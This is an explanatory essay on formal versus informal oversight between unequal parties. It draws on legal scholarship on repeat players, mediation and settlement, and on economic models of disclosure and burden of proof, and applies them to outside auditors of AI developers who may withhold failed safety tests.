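# Formal and informal oversight when one party holds far more information and resources

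## Formal and informal oversight between unequal parties

Oversight means one party checks what another does and can approve it, correct it or warn others about it. Examiners check banks this way, and outside auditors have begun to check developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. In a formal procedure, rules fixed in advance govern who may speak, what counts as evidence, what goes on record and how someone can challenge the decision. In an informal procedure, people decide by discussion, negotiation or discretion, with few fixed rules and often no public record. The two sides are seldom equal. When one knows far more and has far more resources to spend on the process, the choice of procedure may decide whether oversight works at all. Scholars disagree about which kind is better for the weaker side.

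### An auditor with three weeks

Suppose a developer invites an auditor with five staff to spend three weeks judging whether a new model is safe to release. The auditor can prompt the model and send written questions to the developer, but it cannot see the training data or interview the engineers. The developer's lawyers drafted the contract, which lets the developer read the auditor's report before anyone else does.

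The details are invented, but they are close to real practice. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), outside assessors usually work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, with a fraction of the developer's computing budget and staff. They rarely have more than a few weeks, and often have only days. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, received a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release in February 2025.

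The auditor could work informally, calling the developer's staff every other day on the understanding that they will mention anything worrying. Or it could insist on a formal arrangement, with a list of documents due on set dates, a written log of every request and refusal, and an outside person to whom either side can appeal. Which approach gives a team of five the better chance of catching a dangerous model?

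One answer is that informality lets the stronger side dominate unseen. On a call, the developer's staff choose what to bring up. If they avoid mentioning a bad test result, there is no record that they did, and an auditor that hopes to be invited back has a reason not to press. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR conceded that its need for good working relationships with developers affected some of its judgment calls. O'Hara's *The New Jersey Alternative Procedure for Dispute Resolution Act* recounts a similar complaint from the 1980s. Critics of private alternatives to litigation granted that these were quick and efficient, but thought they had too few procedural safeguards to replace the courts to any large degree.

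The rival claim is that formality gives the stronger side rules and costs that it can exploit. The developer's lawyers answer only the question asked, on the last permitted day, and appeal whenever an appeal would cause delay. A developer that has been through many audits (legal scholars call such a party a repeat player) also knows which rules are worth fighting over. And a developer may share less once every disclosure has legal consequences. METR (2026), writing about its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, welcomed the chance to try third-party evaluation "without the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship", but warned readers not to mistake the exercise for robust formal oversight.

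A court can hold a government agency to its own rules. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a US body that watches for threats to the financial system, listed the insurer MetLife as a company whose failure could endanger financial stability. Asimow (2023) notes in *Fair Procedure in Informal Adjudication* that the process included twelve meetings, an informal hearing and 21,000 pages of material. A court still overturned the decision in 2016 because the Council had not followed its own regulations. A defender of formality would reply that rules exist to hold agencies to their word. The case does not settle whether MetLife was a danger.

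*Best Practices for Adjudication Not Involving an Evidentiary Hearing* (2023), a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, describes a complaints programme at the Department of Agriculture. A farmer who thinks the department refused a loan because of race, for example, has 180 days to complain. An investigator, who cannot compel testimony, interviews witnesses, usually by telephone, and assembles a file. An adjudicator then decides from the file without seeing or hearing any witness. In fiscal year 2022, farmers and others filed 279 complaints, and the department decided 82 cases on their merits, one of them in the complainant's favour.

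ACUS blames the lack of a trial-type hearing. If staff help white applicants with the form and leave Black applicants to manage alone, no document will prove it, but cross-examination might reveal it. That fits the first claim. But the department also dismissed about 40 percent of complaints at intake because they came too late or fell outside the programme's scope. In those cases the fixed rules themselves harmed complainants, who apparently had not understood them. Neither figure proves its cause, because nobody knows how many of the 82 complaints were sound, no comparable group got a full hearing, and the office that decides the complaints belongs to the department they are made against.

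### The parts of formality

American lawyers classify the farmers' procedure as "informal adjudication" because no law entitles the parties to an evidentiary hearing. Yet it has a deadline, a written file, a standard of proof and randomly assigned adjudicators. Harrington and Sheffner (2021), in *Informal Administrative Adjudication*, observe that the vast majority of decisions by US federal agencies also depart in some way from the formal, trial-like model.

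Formality has several parts, and the judge Henry Friendly gave a well-known list of them in *Some Kind of Hearing* (1975). Ballotpedia's version of the list includes an unbiased tribunal, notice of the proposed action, a right to know the opposing evidence, a right to cross-examine, and a decision based only on the evidence presented. Seven parts matter most for comparing kinds of oversight. The table pairs each with a US procedure, drawn from ACUS and Asimow, that has that part but lacks at least one other.

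| Part | What it requires | Where it exists without another part |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Criteria and steps announced in advance | Aid for lenders in low-income areas: regulations list the criteria, but rejected applicants have no remedy |
| Written record | A file of what each side submitted | Discrimination complaints by farmers: a full file, but usually no appeal inside the department |
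| Publicity | Outsiders can follow the case or read the result | New national banks: the public can comment, but the regulator explains its decision only briefly |
| Duty to give reasons | The decision-maker explains the outcome | Energy Department loan guarantees: rejected applicants learn why, but cannot appeal |
| Rights to evidence | A party can see the material that bears on the decision | Foreign takeovers: the parties can see unclassified evidence, but courts will not review the president's order |
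| Right of challenge | A party can contest the decision | Bank examinations: a bank can appeal its rating, but the rating stays confidential |
| Review by someone else | A person with no part in the first decision looks again | National Science Foundation grants: an uninvolved official reviews a refusal, without a hearing |

The parts can vary separately, but some are of little use alone. In a 2014 case that Asimow cites, the government had let a company called Ralls present evidence about its acquisition of an American business. An appeals court held that this was not enough, because Ralls had not seen the unclassified evidence against it and so could not address the government's concerns or rebut the facts behind them. A right to challenge a decision has the same weakness when the decision-maker gives no reasons, because the losing party does not know what to attack. Similarly, the auditor's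 log of refused requests puts no public pressure on the developer if the contract keeps the log confidential.

The parts of a formal process also differ in how much time they take. An official can write a paragraph of reasons in about an hour, while a hearing with witnesses can take days. ACUS therefore recommends a middle course for agencies that hold no hearings, consisting of notice with reasons, a chance to submit evidence and argument, suitable standards of neutrality, and published procedures. Because formality has several parts, a reader who sees that "formality helped" in a study needs to know which of them the researchers examined.

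### Who gathers the evidence

A separate choice concerns who does the digging. In an adversarial procedure, opposing parties gather and present the evidence, and a neutral person decides between them. In a judge-led procedure, which lawyers call inquisitorial, the decision-maker gathers the evidence and asks the questions. It is easy to equate "formal" with "adversarial", since the familiar courtroom trial is both. But all four combinations exist:

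- Formal and adversarial: a civil trial. The parties' lawyers call and cross-examine the witnesses, and the judge is relatively passive.
- Formal and judge-led: a Social Security disability hearing. The judge must be neutral and may use only the evidence on the record, but takes charge of how it comes out. According to ACUS, these cases make up the great majority of hearings under the formal provisions of the main US statute on agency procedure.
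- Informal and adversarial: much commercial arbitration. Two firms strike names off a list until an acceptable arbitrator remains, and then each argues its side. When O'Hara wrote in 1988, the standard American form for starting a case left one inch of space for the claim.
- Informal and judge-led: an application to open a national bank. The regulator investigates, takes public comments, meets whom it likes and holds a hearing only if it sees a need.

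The imagined AI audit resembles the bank application. The auditor runs the tests and asks the questions, and nobody argues against release. A judge-led procedure can spare a weak party the expense of building a case, but only if the decision-maker can get the facts. A disability claimant normally wants the judge to see her medical records, whereas a developer may prefer that the auditor never learn of a failed safety test.

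### The information gap and the resource gap

"Weaker" can refer to a gap in information or in resources. The information gap is the difference between what the two sides know about the facts to be decided. The resource gap is the difference in the money, staff, expertise and time they can spend on the procedure. The two often occur together, as with the auditor, but either can exist without the other. A wealthy investor may know almost nothing about the company that misled her, and a tenant without a lawyer may know that the boiler was broken all winter. O'Hara cites a 1983 estimate that one percent of Americans, mainly corporations and wealthy individuals, used 95 percent of the country's legal services, but this figure measures only the resource gap.

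The distinction between information and resources matters because a procedure can narrow one gap and widen the other. Suppose an auditor has a right to documents and the developer sends 10,000 pages. The information gap has nominally narrowed. But an auditor with five people working forty hours a week has 600 hours in three weeks, and reading at two minutes a page takes 333 of them. Disputes take up the rest. If each contested request, with its objection, reply and ruling, takes each side 100 hours, it uses a sixth of the auditor's total time but less than one percent of the 12,000 hours available to a developer with a hundred people on the matter.

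An informal half-hour call between an auditor and engineers takes little time from either side, so the resource gap matters less, but the auditor learns only what the engineers choose to mention. Sometimes the call also leaves the auditor better informed, because an engineer explains in five minutes what no document would have made clear. The auditor cannot easily tell whether a call has done this or has left out something important.

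### Weak claimants and weak overseers

In oversight the weaker party is often the overseer, whereas in studies of courts it is usually a claimant or tenant who has to persuade a judge. A regulator may understand a model far less well than the team that trained it and still have the legal power to block its release. Brundage and colleagues think most governments will have trouble hiring and keeping enough specialists to follow such a fast-moving technology.

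Claimants and overseers can both be outmatched but need different things. The tenant with the broken boiler has the facts but needs a lawyer, whereas an AI regulator may have excellent lawyers and too little information. Their positions can also differ because of the burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the matter. A claimant who cannot prove her case normally gets nothing. A regulator is in the same position if it must prove that a model is dangerous before it can act. If the developer must instead show that the model is safe before release, the regulator can wait, and delay hurts the developer. A private auditor is usually worse off than a regulator under either rule, since it cannot stop anything and can report its findings only if its contract allows it to.

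The party that the government is deciding about usually gets notice, reasons and a right to challenge the decision. When a farmer faces the Department of Agriculture, that is the weaker party. But MetLife, a large insurer with the means to use such protections, had the same kind. Asimow, drawing on the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, warns that every added requirement takes up agency staff time, can lengthen the agency's backlog and gives dissatisfied parties another ground for going to court. An AI regulator bound by such requirements would owe these protections to the developer.

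So evidence from courts applies only partly to oversight. A right of appeal that helps tenants might not help an AI regulator, because the developer would probably be the one appealing. The evidence is a better guide for a private auditor, which, like a tenant, cannot impose an outcome, although the auditor's main disadvantage is a lack of information. Unlike a tenant, who is in court on her own behalf, an overseer acts for an absent public, so a relaxed working relationship might suit the auditor and the developer without making the public any safer.

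### What each kind of evidence can show

Legal and economic theory can show what follows from given assumptions, for example that a party will hide bad news when nobody can tell hiding it from having none. Other methods are needed to find out how often those assumptions hold. Laboratory experiments are the best way to isolate a cause because they can change one feature of a procedure and keep the rest constant. But the experimenter creates the information gap by handing out facts, and the volunteers play for a few dollars without the help of a legal department. Field experiments test changes in a real inspectorate or court, where people have something to lose, though usually in one place and with one feature at a time.

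Court records cover thousands of real disputes, but people choose whether to sue, settle or mediate, so a low success rate may reflect a bad procedure or a run of weak cases. This makes the farmers' one win in 82 hard to interpret. Asimow reports that the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed Chicago residents with experience of the police and courts, and found them as satisfied with informal procedures such as plea bargains and mediation as with formal trials. Satisfaction is relevant to whether people accept a decision, but it is weak evidence that the procedure protected them, because people do not resent the loss of evidence they never heard of.

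Records of regulation come closest to the problem of the weak overseer, because regulators in banking or aviation often learn the facts from the companies they oversee. But there are few cases, and several things tend to change at once. Successful oversight may also leave little record, whereas disasters attract investigators. AI audit records are the most direct evidence, but they go back only a few years, and auditors wrote some of them under contracts that let the developer decide what could be published.

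## Arguments from law and social theory about whom informality helps

### Why repeat players win under neutral rules

In 1974 the legal scholar Marc Galanter, in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, asked when ordinary people can use litigation to gain ground on the powerful. While most studies of law began with the rules and traced their effects on people, he began by dividing people according to how often they go to court. An insurance company deals with accident claims every day, while an accident victim probably makes one in her life. Galanter called parties like the insurer repeat players and parties like the victim one-shotters, and argued that this difference would produce unequal results even under neutral rules.

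A repeat player in his sense has many cases, little at stake in any one of them, and enough money to plan for the long run. A drunk whom the police arrest every month doesn't qualify, even though he is in court often. A one-shotter's claim is either too big for her to gamble with or too small to be worth enforcing.

Galanter counted nine advantages that repeat players have, several of which arise before there is any dispute. A landlord, for example, writes the lease and collects the deposit, so when the tenant complains about the boiler, the terms favour the landlord, who already holds the money. Each further case also costs a repeat player less, because its specialists have argued the point before. Repeat players get to know officials too. In one small-claims court he cites, the clerk scheduled one or two heavy users each day to even out the work. An observer there saw no other favouritism,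 but thought the clerk was more receptive to a creditor he knew than to a debtor he had never met.

A repeat player can also risk losing individual cases to do better across all of them. Suppose an injured woman has an even chance of winning $100,000 at trial. Her claim is worth $50,000 on average, but if she cannot afford to come away with nothing, she may accept $30,000. An insurer that settles a hundred such claims pays $2 million less than their combined expected value, and it can take the occasional claimant who refuses to settle to trial because one loss matters little to it. Its threats to fight are also believable because it has a reputation to maintain. The one-shotter has the small advantage that she will never deal with the insurer again, so she can fight as hard as she likes without fear of reprisal.

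The subtlest advantage is the ability to shape the rules by choosing which cases to settle. Galanter quotes a study by Stewart Macaulay of American car manufacturers sued by dealers whose franchises they had cancelled. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 of its lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because it wanted rulings that would guide later cases. It could settle when the facts favoured the dealer, and fight and appeal when they did not. Dealers who were offered money took it, since they had no reason to care about the next dealer, and so the courts heard a run of cases that favoured the manufacturers.

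Only some of these advantages depend on formal procedure. Playing for rules requires courts whose decisions bind later ones, and private mediation creates no precedent. But friendly relations with the clerk are worth more where there are fewer rules. Moving disputes out of court would therefore remove some of the repeat player's advantages and strengthen others, and the theory doesn't establish which effect is larger.

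In this account, courts make matters worse because they are passive and overloaded. A common-law judge waits for the parties to bring evidence, even though one of them may be unable to afford an investigator. Courts also receive far more claims than they can hear in full, and the delay benefits whoever already has the money or the goods.

For these reasons Galanter expected little from better rules alone. Tenants in Detroit gained new defences against eviction, such as the landlord's failure to meet his own obligations. Landlords still got everything they asked for in 97 percent of cases. Tenants raised the new defences in only 3 percent, although the researchers thought that many more had a valid one. Courts have no staff to check whether anyone follows the rules they announce, and even a claimant who wins may not be paid. In a survey of 195 successful claimants in two Manhattan small-claims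 courts, only half of those with a judgment collected it, compared with 82 percent of those who had settled. This difference favours informality, although defendants who agree to settle are presumably also readier to pay.

He expected more from organising the weaker side. A tenants' union, or a body such as ASCAP, which collects royalties for songwriters, combines claims that are too small to pursue separately, spreads the risk of losing and hires specialists. In effect, it turns many one-shotters into one repeat player. More lawyers alone would help less, because professional ethics forbid a lawyer for accident victims to sacrifice one client's case to get a better rule, while an insurer's lawyer may advise the insurer to give up a case for that purpose. Bringing many cases at once can make up for some of this. A lawyer at a New York legal-aid office said the Welfare Department could buy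 off a single claimant, but a thousand simultaneous cases forced it to change its practice.

Lempert (1999), in *A Classic at 25*, objected that nobody had separated the effects of repeat play from those of wealth and power. Habitual offenders know the courts well but receive stiffer sentences than first-time offenders. One study of federal appeals between 1925 and 1988 found that the federal government won 51.3 percent of the appeals it brought, businesses 30.8 percent and individuals 26.1 percent. The researchers took this as a sign of a repeat-player advantage. But government lawyers earn the same whether or not they appeal, and often have more cases than they can handle, so they may drop the weak ones. Lempert wanted a comparison between powerful parties who litigate often and equally powerful ones who do not. Only a study of Russian companies came close, and it found no consistent effect.

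Galanter could answer that he built resources into his definition, but then experience is no longer a separate explanation. This matters for the auditor with five staff, which will gradually catch up by examining one developer after another if experience is what counts, but not if money is. Galanter did think his analysis also applied to regulation. His example was parking near a pier, where the rules came to favor the shipping companies and dockworkers who were always there, at the expense of visitors.

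### Prejudice and pressure in informal settings

A one-shotter loses because she lacks money and experience, but Delgado, Dunn and colleagues (1985), in *Fairness and Formality*, were concerned with people who lose because someone else in the room is prejudiced against them. They warned that the move from trials to mediation and arbitration, which American reformers were then promoting, would put disempowered people at greater risk of such prejudice.

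The argument depends on the claim that many people are publicly committed to equality but also have private dislikes they would be embarrassed to express, and that which of the two guides them depends on the setting. A courtroom's robes, flag, audience and set order of speaking remind people of the public commitment and make lapses visible. Rules of evidence exclude irrelevant remarks about a party's character or background, and a party can ask a biased judge to step down. In a mediator's office, the talk is private and wanders into personal matters, and there is much less to stop people from acting on their dislikes. On this view, formality makes people act on their prejudices less often without making them less prejudiced. Thibaut, Walker and Lind had already found laboratory evidence for a related idea, that adversarial argument can offset a decision-maker's bias.

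Delgado and colleagues accepted that informal methods were fast and cheap, and advised reserving them for parties of comparable power and status rather than abolishing them. But most of the research behind their argument dealt with prejudice in general, so their claim about mediated disputes was a prediction. Other researchers later tested it on small claims in Albuquerque.

Cole (2017), in *The Lost Promise of Arbitration*, replied that arbitration was no longer the loose procedure it had been in 1985. Under pressure from critics, it had acquired enough structure to resemble litigation while remaining cheaper, and it might now protect minority parties better than a court does. She wanted to go further by requiring arbitrators to write reasoned opinions and by appointing a more diverse group of them. Her reply assumes that formality promotes equality. If she is right, arbitration is an example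 of formal procedure working outside the courts, so it does not support informality or answer the objection to mediation.

In the same law review volume, Delgado (2017), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Alternative Dispute Resolution*, wrote that large controlled studies had since confirmed the warning: minorities, women and the poor did better in court, even after accounting for the higher cost. By then he was also worried that people were being forced into arbitration, as companies had put arbitration clauses into the small print of contracts for college loans, medical services and information technology. Adding structure to the hearing does not address this complaint, because the party that wrote the contract, usually a repeat player, also chose where disputes would go.

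*Against Settlement* (1984), by the Yale law professor Owen Fiss, compares settlement to plea bargaining, where the weaker side consents but often has little choice. His objection does not rely on any theory of prejudice. The poorer party may be unable to pay for the investigation that would tell her what her claim is worth. She may accept less because she needs the money at once. Or she may be unable to finance a trial, in which case her opponent knows that her threat to go on is empty. Fiss admitted that wealth matters at trial as well, but a judge can ask his own questions, call a witness or invite an outside group to contribute, and nobody does this in a negotiation. He also thought that a judgment serves people outside the case by stating what the law requires, which parties who settle have no reason to do.

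His comparison is generous to courts because it sets settlement against a trial before an attentive judge. In an overloaded court, a claimant who refuses to settle may wait a long time and then get a judge who has no time to question anyone.

Trina Grillo's *The Mediation Alternative* (1991) examines custody mediation between divorcing parents, which California law then required. In her account, mediators steered parents away from blame and the past, and treated anger as an obstacle. This seemingly even-handed approach prevented a mother from making a case that rested largely on what the father did during the marriage. A woman who has learned to put relationships first may also give way to keep the peace, and the mediator could keep her lawyer out. In some counties, the mediator recommended a custody arrangement to the judge if the talks failed, so a parent who seemed uncooperative risked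 an unfavorable recommendation. Grillo was criticizing compulsory mediation, and a woman who chooses to mediate and can leave is much less exposed to these pressures.

Jo Freeman, a political scientist and activist, had made a more general argument in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, which grew out of a talk she gave in 1970. The women's groups she knew had rejected leaders and rules on principle. She argued that they still had a structure, made up of friends who talked between meetings and tended to agree before anyone else had heard of the question. Newcomers did not know how the group reached decisions, so they had little influence on them. And since nobody officially held power, the group had no way to take it from those who held it in practice. This can happen without differences in money or any prejudice, because the weaker party does not know how things work. An auditor who relies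 on friendly calls has the same problem. Freeman recommended that groups assign tasks to named people by vote, rotate those tasks and give everyone the same information, rather than adopt an ordinary hierarchy.

### Formal rights that people cannot use

Formal procedure also favours the strong because it costs money. Parties must pay for lawyers, expert witnesses, investigators and transcripts, and as Galanter pointed out, lawyers have an interest in keeping the law complicated enough for people to need them.

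*The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) argues that American courts already offer ordinary defendants most of the formal rights they could ask for, but that these rights achieve little because so few people can use them. In the typical civil case, a bank, debt buyer or corporate landlord with a lawyer sues a person without one. The share of state-court contract cases in which both sides had lawyers fell from 94 percent in 1992 to 20 percent in 2013, almost entirely because fewer defendants had them. In Los Angeles eviction cases in 2023, about 92 percent of landlords had a lawyer, compared with 13 percent of tenants.

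Roughly nine in ten people sued for a debt file no answer, and about 70 percent of debt cases end in a default judgment, which the creditor wins because nobody opposed the claim. Some of these people are sensible not to respond, since they owe the money and a defence would cost more than it could save. Others never received the papers or could not work out what to do with them.

High default rates would matter less if the judgments were correct. In Los Angeles, staff lawyers have checked proposed default judgments in some types of debt cases since 2015. A case-by-case study nevertheless found that more than 10 percent of the judgments had legal defects that should have blocked them or substantially reduced the amount. Another 30 percent had faults serious enough to require the creditor to refile or amend. Marcus and colleagues plausibly infer that courts without such checks do worse, but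 they have no comparable figures for those courts.

They would keep the right to be heard and have the court do some of the work that a lawyer would have done, rather than make courts informal. Suppose a tenant says her flat is unfit to live in but doesn't know she has to show that she told the landlord. A passive judge would rule against her, while an active judge would ask whether she told him and explain how to put any letter she sent him on the record. The court would also audit its own results, as the Social Security Administration does by sampling benefit decisions at random. The US Supreme Court adopted part of this approach in *Turner v. Rogers* (2011). It refused to guarantee a lawyer to a father facing jail over unpaid child support, but held that the state then had to provide other safeguards, including a way to find out whether he could pay.

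Judith Resnik, a legal scholar, warned in 1982 that judges who manage cases erode the traditional safeguards. Marcus and colleagues take the danger seriously. An active judge asks questions based on a guess about what the litigant wants, and a judge with a long list of cases relies on mental shortcuts. These conditions closely resemble those in which Delgado and colleagues expected prejudice to influence decisions, which is one reason to keep the adversarial rights in place. The figures do not support private bargaining either. Debt and eviction cases that do not end in default increasingly end in standard settlements that the institution's lawyers drafted beforehand, sometimes after talks in a crowded court corridor.

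Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, described a failure in which the court itself lacks information. American civil-rights law prohibited employers from discriminating but left unclear what they had to do to comply. Companies responded with measures that outsiders could see, such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and internal grievance procedures. These spread as personnel managers and lawyers recommended them to one another as protection against lawsuits, but only some changed how companies treated their staff. Judges, who cannot watch a firm decide whom to promote, came to accept these structures as evidence of fair treatment, so employers helped define the law they had to obey.

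In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined 1,024 federal opinions in employment-discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly deferred to employers' internal structures without asking how well they worked, most readily when the plaintiff had little power. An earlier article by Edelman and Mark Suchman, which Lempert discusses, found that companies ran what amounted to private courts, whose decisions could keep a dispute from reaching a public judge at all. Judges usually insist that these private systems follow norms close to the law's and use procedures that seem fair, but Lempert wondered whether judges would have given up the cases so readily if their dockets had been less crowded.

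A defender of formality might say that Edelman's employers adopted only parts of it. A grievance office may have rules and files, but its staff work for the company and outsiders rarely see the results. Publicity and independent review would supply what is missing. That is a reasonable answer, but a judge would still have to tell from the outside whether the reviewer was really independent, and anyone reading a developer's safety policy has the same difficulty.

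### Predictions that data could test

Both sides can describe a procedure that would fail a weak party, so the argument depends on how often each failure happens. They disagree on at least six points that researchers could check.

- Delgado and colleagues expect the gap between minority and white parties with similar cases to be wider before a mediator than before a judge. Cole expects arbitrators who follow trial-like rules to do at least as well as courts. A test needs comparable cases that went each way, preferably at random.
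- Fiss's argument implies that poorer claimants settle for less than a court would award. Supporters of settlement expect them to be better off once they have paid their costs. The figure to compare is what claimants actually collect, minus what they spent, with some allowance for how long it took.
- If formal rights protect people by themselves, a new defence for tenants should reduce evictions. Galanter and Marcus and colleagues expect little change unless tenants also get a lawyer, an organisation or an active judge. Experiments that give help to some tenants and not to others can show how much the help adds.
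- Questions from the judge should do most for the party without a lawyer, if Marcus and colleagues are right. Resnik's warning suggests that the judge's own impressions will count for more as well. Laboratory studies can test both by changing who gathers the evidence.
- Edelman expects organisations with impressive compliance offices to win more cases without necessarily behaving better. Anyone who trusts the offices expects conduct to improve too. Checking this takes a measure of conduct that the organisation does not produce itself, such as an unannounced inspection.
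- Close ties between overseers and the people they oversee should lead to gentler treatment, on the arguments of Galanter and Freeman, while supporters of informality expect such overseers to learn more. Both could be true, so the records have to show what inspectors discovered as well as what they punished.

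## Economic models of getting facts from a better-informed party

Legal scholars mostly ask how a procedure treats the people in it, while economists who write about trials tend to ask, more narrowly, which rules will get the facts out of a party that knows them and cares only about winning. The economists' answers conflict, mostly because they start from different assumptions about who can find the evidence and what the decision-maker knows about that.

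Most of this work deals with hard evidence, which a party can withhold but not forge. A safety test log comes close to hard evidence if an outsider can rerun the test.

### How scepticism can force disclosure

*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model has a lower lifetime cost, including fuel. The chart may be accurate, but a careful customer will wonder why the salesman chose that comparison and what others would have shown.

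Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 articles, showed that suspicion of silence can lead a better-informed party to reveal everything. Suppose an auditor knows that a developer has tested an AI model and counted its serious failures, and that zero, one, two and three failures are equally likely. If the auditor assumed that a silent developer had found the average number, 1.5, a developer with zero or one would publish the result. Only developers with two or three would then stay silent, so the auditor would raise its estimate to 2.5, and a developer with two would gain by publishing. Only a developer with three would still have no reason to publish, so the auditor could infer its result from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling. The auditor learns everything by assuming the worst about whatever the developer leaves out, without needing an opponent to argue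 the other side or any power to search files.

For this to work, the auditor has to know that the developer has the result and which way the developer would like to push the decision, and publishing must cost little. The auditor also has to know what to ask about, since it won't notice that results are missing for a kind of failure it has never heard of. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between interested parties can make up for such ignorance. A decision-maker who is well informed about the issues and thinks strategically may not need competition. If she isn't, competition is generally not enough, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one of them will then bring up whatever hurts the other.

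An opponent can expose what the other side withholds only if the opponent has the evidence too. A landlord and a tenant, for example, may both know about a broken boiler. In a typical AI audit, nobody outside the developer has seen the failed test, so no rival can reveal it and the auditor has to rely on scepticism.

Scepticism is easier to apply in a formal procedure. If the developer must send the auditor twelve named test results by Friday and sends only eleven, the auditor knows which one is missing. On an informal call, the auditor may not have asked for the twelfth result, and so may not notice that it was left out.

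Parties can sometimes slant their evidence as well as hide it. In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, Emons and Fluet model parties who can exaggerate at a cost. In their model, the two sides never both testify. A side testifies when the facts strongly favour it, and neither does when the facts are close to what the arbiter already expected.

### When nobody knows whether there was a test

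Company managers often keep earnings forecasts to themselves, although the unravelling argument implies that investors should penalize them for it. One explanation in Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) is that investors can't tell whether a manager has a forecast to release, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. A witness who says he cannot remember benefits from the same doubt, because he may be hiding something or may really have forgotten. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general, whose motives for saying this were still unclear some ten years later.

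The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose an AI model is dangerous with probability 0.2, and the developer has run a test that settles the question with probability *t*. The developer publishes good results and hides bad ones. All dangerous models then come with silence, and so do the safe models that nobody tested. By Bayes' rule, the chance of danger after silence is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8(1 − *t*)).

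For a hundred such models, twenty of them dangerous, this gives:

| Chance that the developer ran the test | Dangerous models, all silent | Safe models, silent | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 40 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 16 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 1 |

At *t* = 0.5, ten developers know that their model is dangerous, and the overseer can't tell them apart from the fifty that never ran the test. An overseer that blocks a release only when danger is more likely than not would let all sixty through. It would block silent developers only if *t* rose above 0.75.

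For oversight, this means that a duty to test makes silence informative if the overseer knows that the test took place, for instance because an outside laboratory ran it. The overseer doesn't have to see the result. Without such a duty, *t* may also fall, because a developer that can release its model while saying nothing gains little from running a test that might go badly. If no developer tests, silence leaves the overseer with the 20 percent it started from.

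Partial verification also helps. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye studied investors who sometimes find out whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to find out, the worse news has to be before the firm withholds it. In the example with *t* = 0.5, an auditor that could tell half the time whether a test had taken place would expose about five of the ten developers with a bad result.

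In *Covert learning and disclosure*, Escudé (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion about parties that secretly decide how much to learn. The receiver is then as sceptical as possible and ends up learning everything the party discovered. But the receiver learns only what the party chose to find out, so this does not replace a duty to investigate.

The example also assumes that a single test is enough. If a dangerous model passes a weaker test one time in ten, a developer that runs it ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one pass it can publish. A developer with a duty to test must therefore also record every run. Litigants can do much the same with expert witnesses. *Centralized vs. Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony* (Kim, 2015) quotes the legal scholar Samuel Gross, who explained that an American litigant can informally consult a dozen experts, retain five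 and at the last moment name the most favourable one as a witness. The other side generally has no right to learn what the other experts thought.

### Who should lose when the evidence runs out

When a party can plausibly claim to have no evidence, the decision-maker needs a rule for judging incomplete evidence. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, considered an arbitrator who must decide how much a defendant owes a plaintiff and cannot check what either of them knows. The unravelling argument does not apply in this setting, but the arbitrator can still use a fairly simple rule that accounts for how well informed each side is likely to be.

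Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, worked out such a rule for negligence cases, where the aim is to make people such as doctors take care. Both sides have a basic file. Either may also have a second one, and the court doesn't know who does. In one numerical example, the basic file, taken at face value, makes negligence 1.7 times as likely as proper care, and the second file would either clear the doctor or condemn him.

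Suppose neither side produces the second file. If the doctor had an 80 percent chance of having it and the patient 60 percent, the most likely reason is that it was bad for the doctor. The odds of negligence rise to about three to one, and the doctor should lose. If the percentages are reversed, the patient's silence is more suspicious. The odds drop to slightly below even, and the patient should lose on the same basic file. The burden of proof should generally fall on the better-informed side, unless the evidence already available points strongly the other way.

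Civil procedure ordinarily puts the burden of proof on the plaintiff, regardless of which side knows more. This is often a poor fit when a patient sues a hospital, because the hospital has more of the information. It is roughly right in debt cases, because the creditor has the records, though a default judgment often lets the creditor win without proving much.

Demougin and Fluet found that the same standard of proof can support two stable patterns of behaviour. In the better one, the court holds silence against the doctor, so doctors with favourable evidence produce it, and the court is right to suspect those who don't. In the other, the court draws no conclusion from silence, so doctors with favourable evidence have no reason to go to the trouble of producing it. Silence then means little, and the court is right to ignore it. An overseer that has never penalised a missing test result may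 be stuck in the second pattern, even though every decision it makes is reasonable. To escape it, Demougin and Fluet suggest that a statute or higher court can assign the burden of proof in advance, or a more active judge can announce during the case how he will rule if he hears nothing more.

A fixed burden of proof is part of formal procedure, so this is an argument for formality, but such a burden requires few of the other parts of a trial. An auditor could tell a developer in writing that it will report a risk as unresolved unless the developer provides a certain result, if the auditor's contract lets it publish that.

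Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, used the burden of proof to compare adversarial and judge-led procedures. He found the adversarial procedure strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. A judge who searches and finds nothing decisive learns little, but one who hears two inconclusive cases can consider which side would have presented decisive evidence if the facts had favored it, and rule against that side.

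His result holds even when one party has far more information than the other, as long as the arbitrator knows about the gap. It may fail if she misjudges the gap. Suppose the public believes that an auditor had full access to a developer's records, when the auditor actually saw very little. The public will then find the absence of bad findings reassuring, though it should count for almost nothing. In a related result by Kim, a litigant's failure to present an expert opinion counts against him if the judge believes that only he consulted an expert. If the judge believes that both litigants consulted experts and neither presents an opinion, the two silences cancel out.

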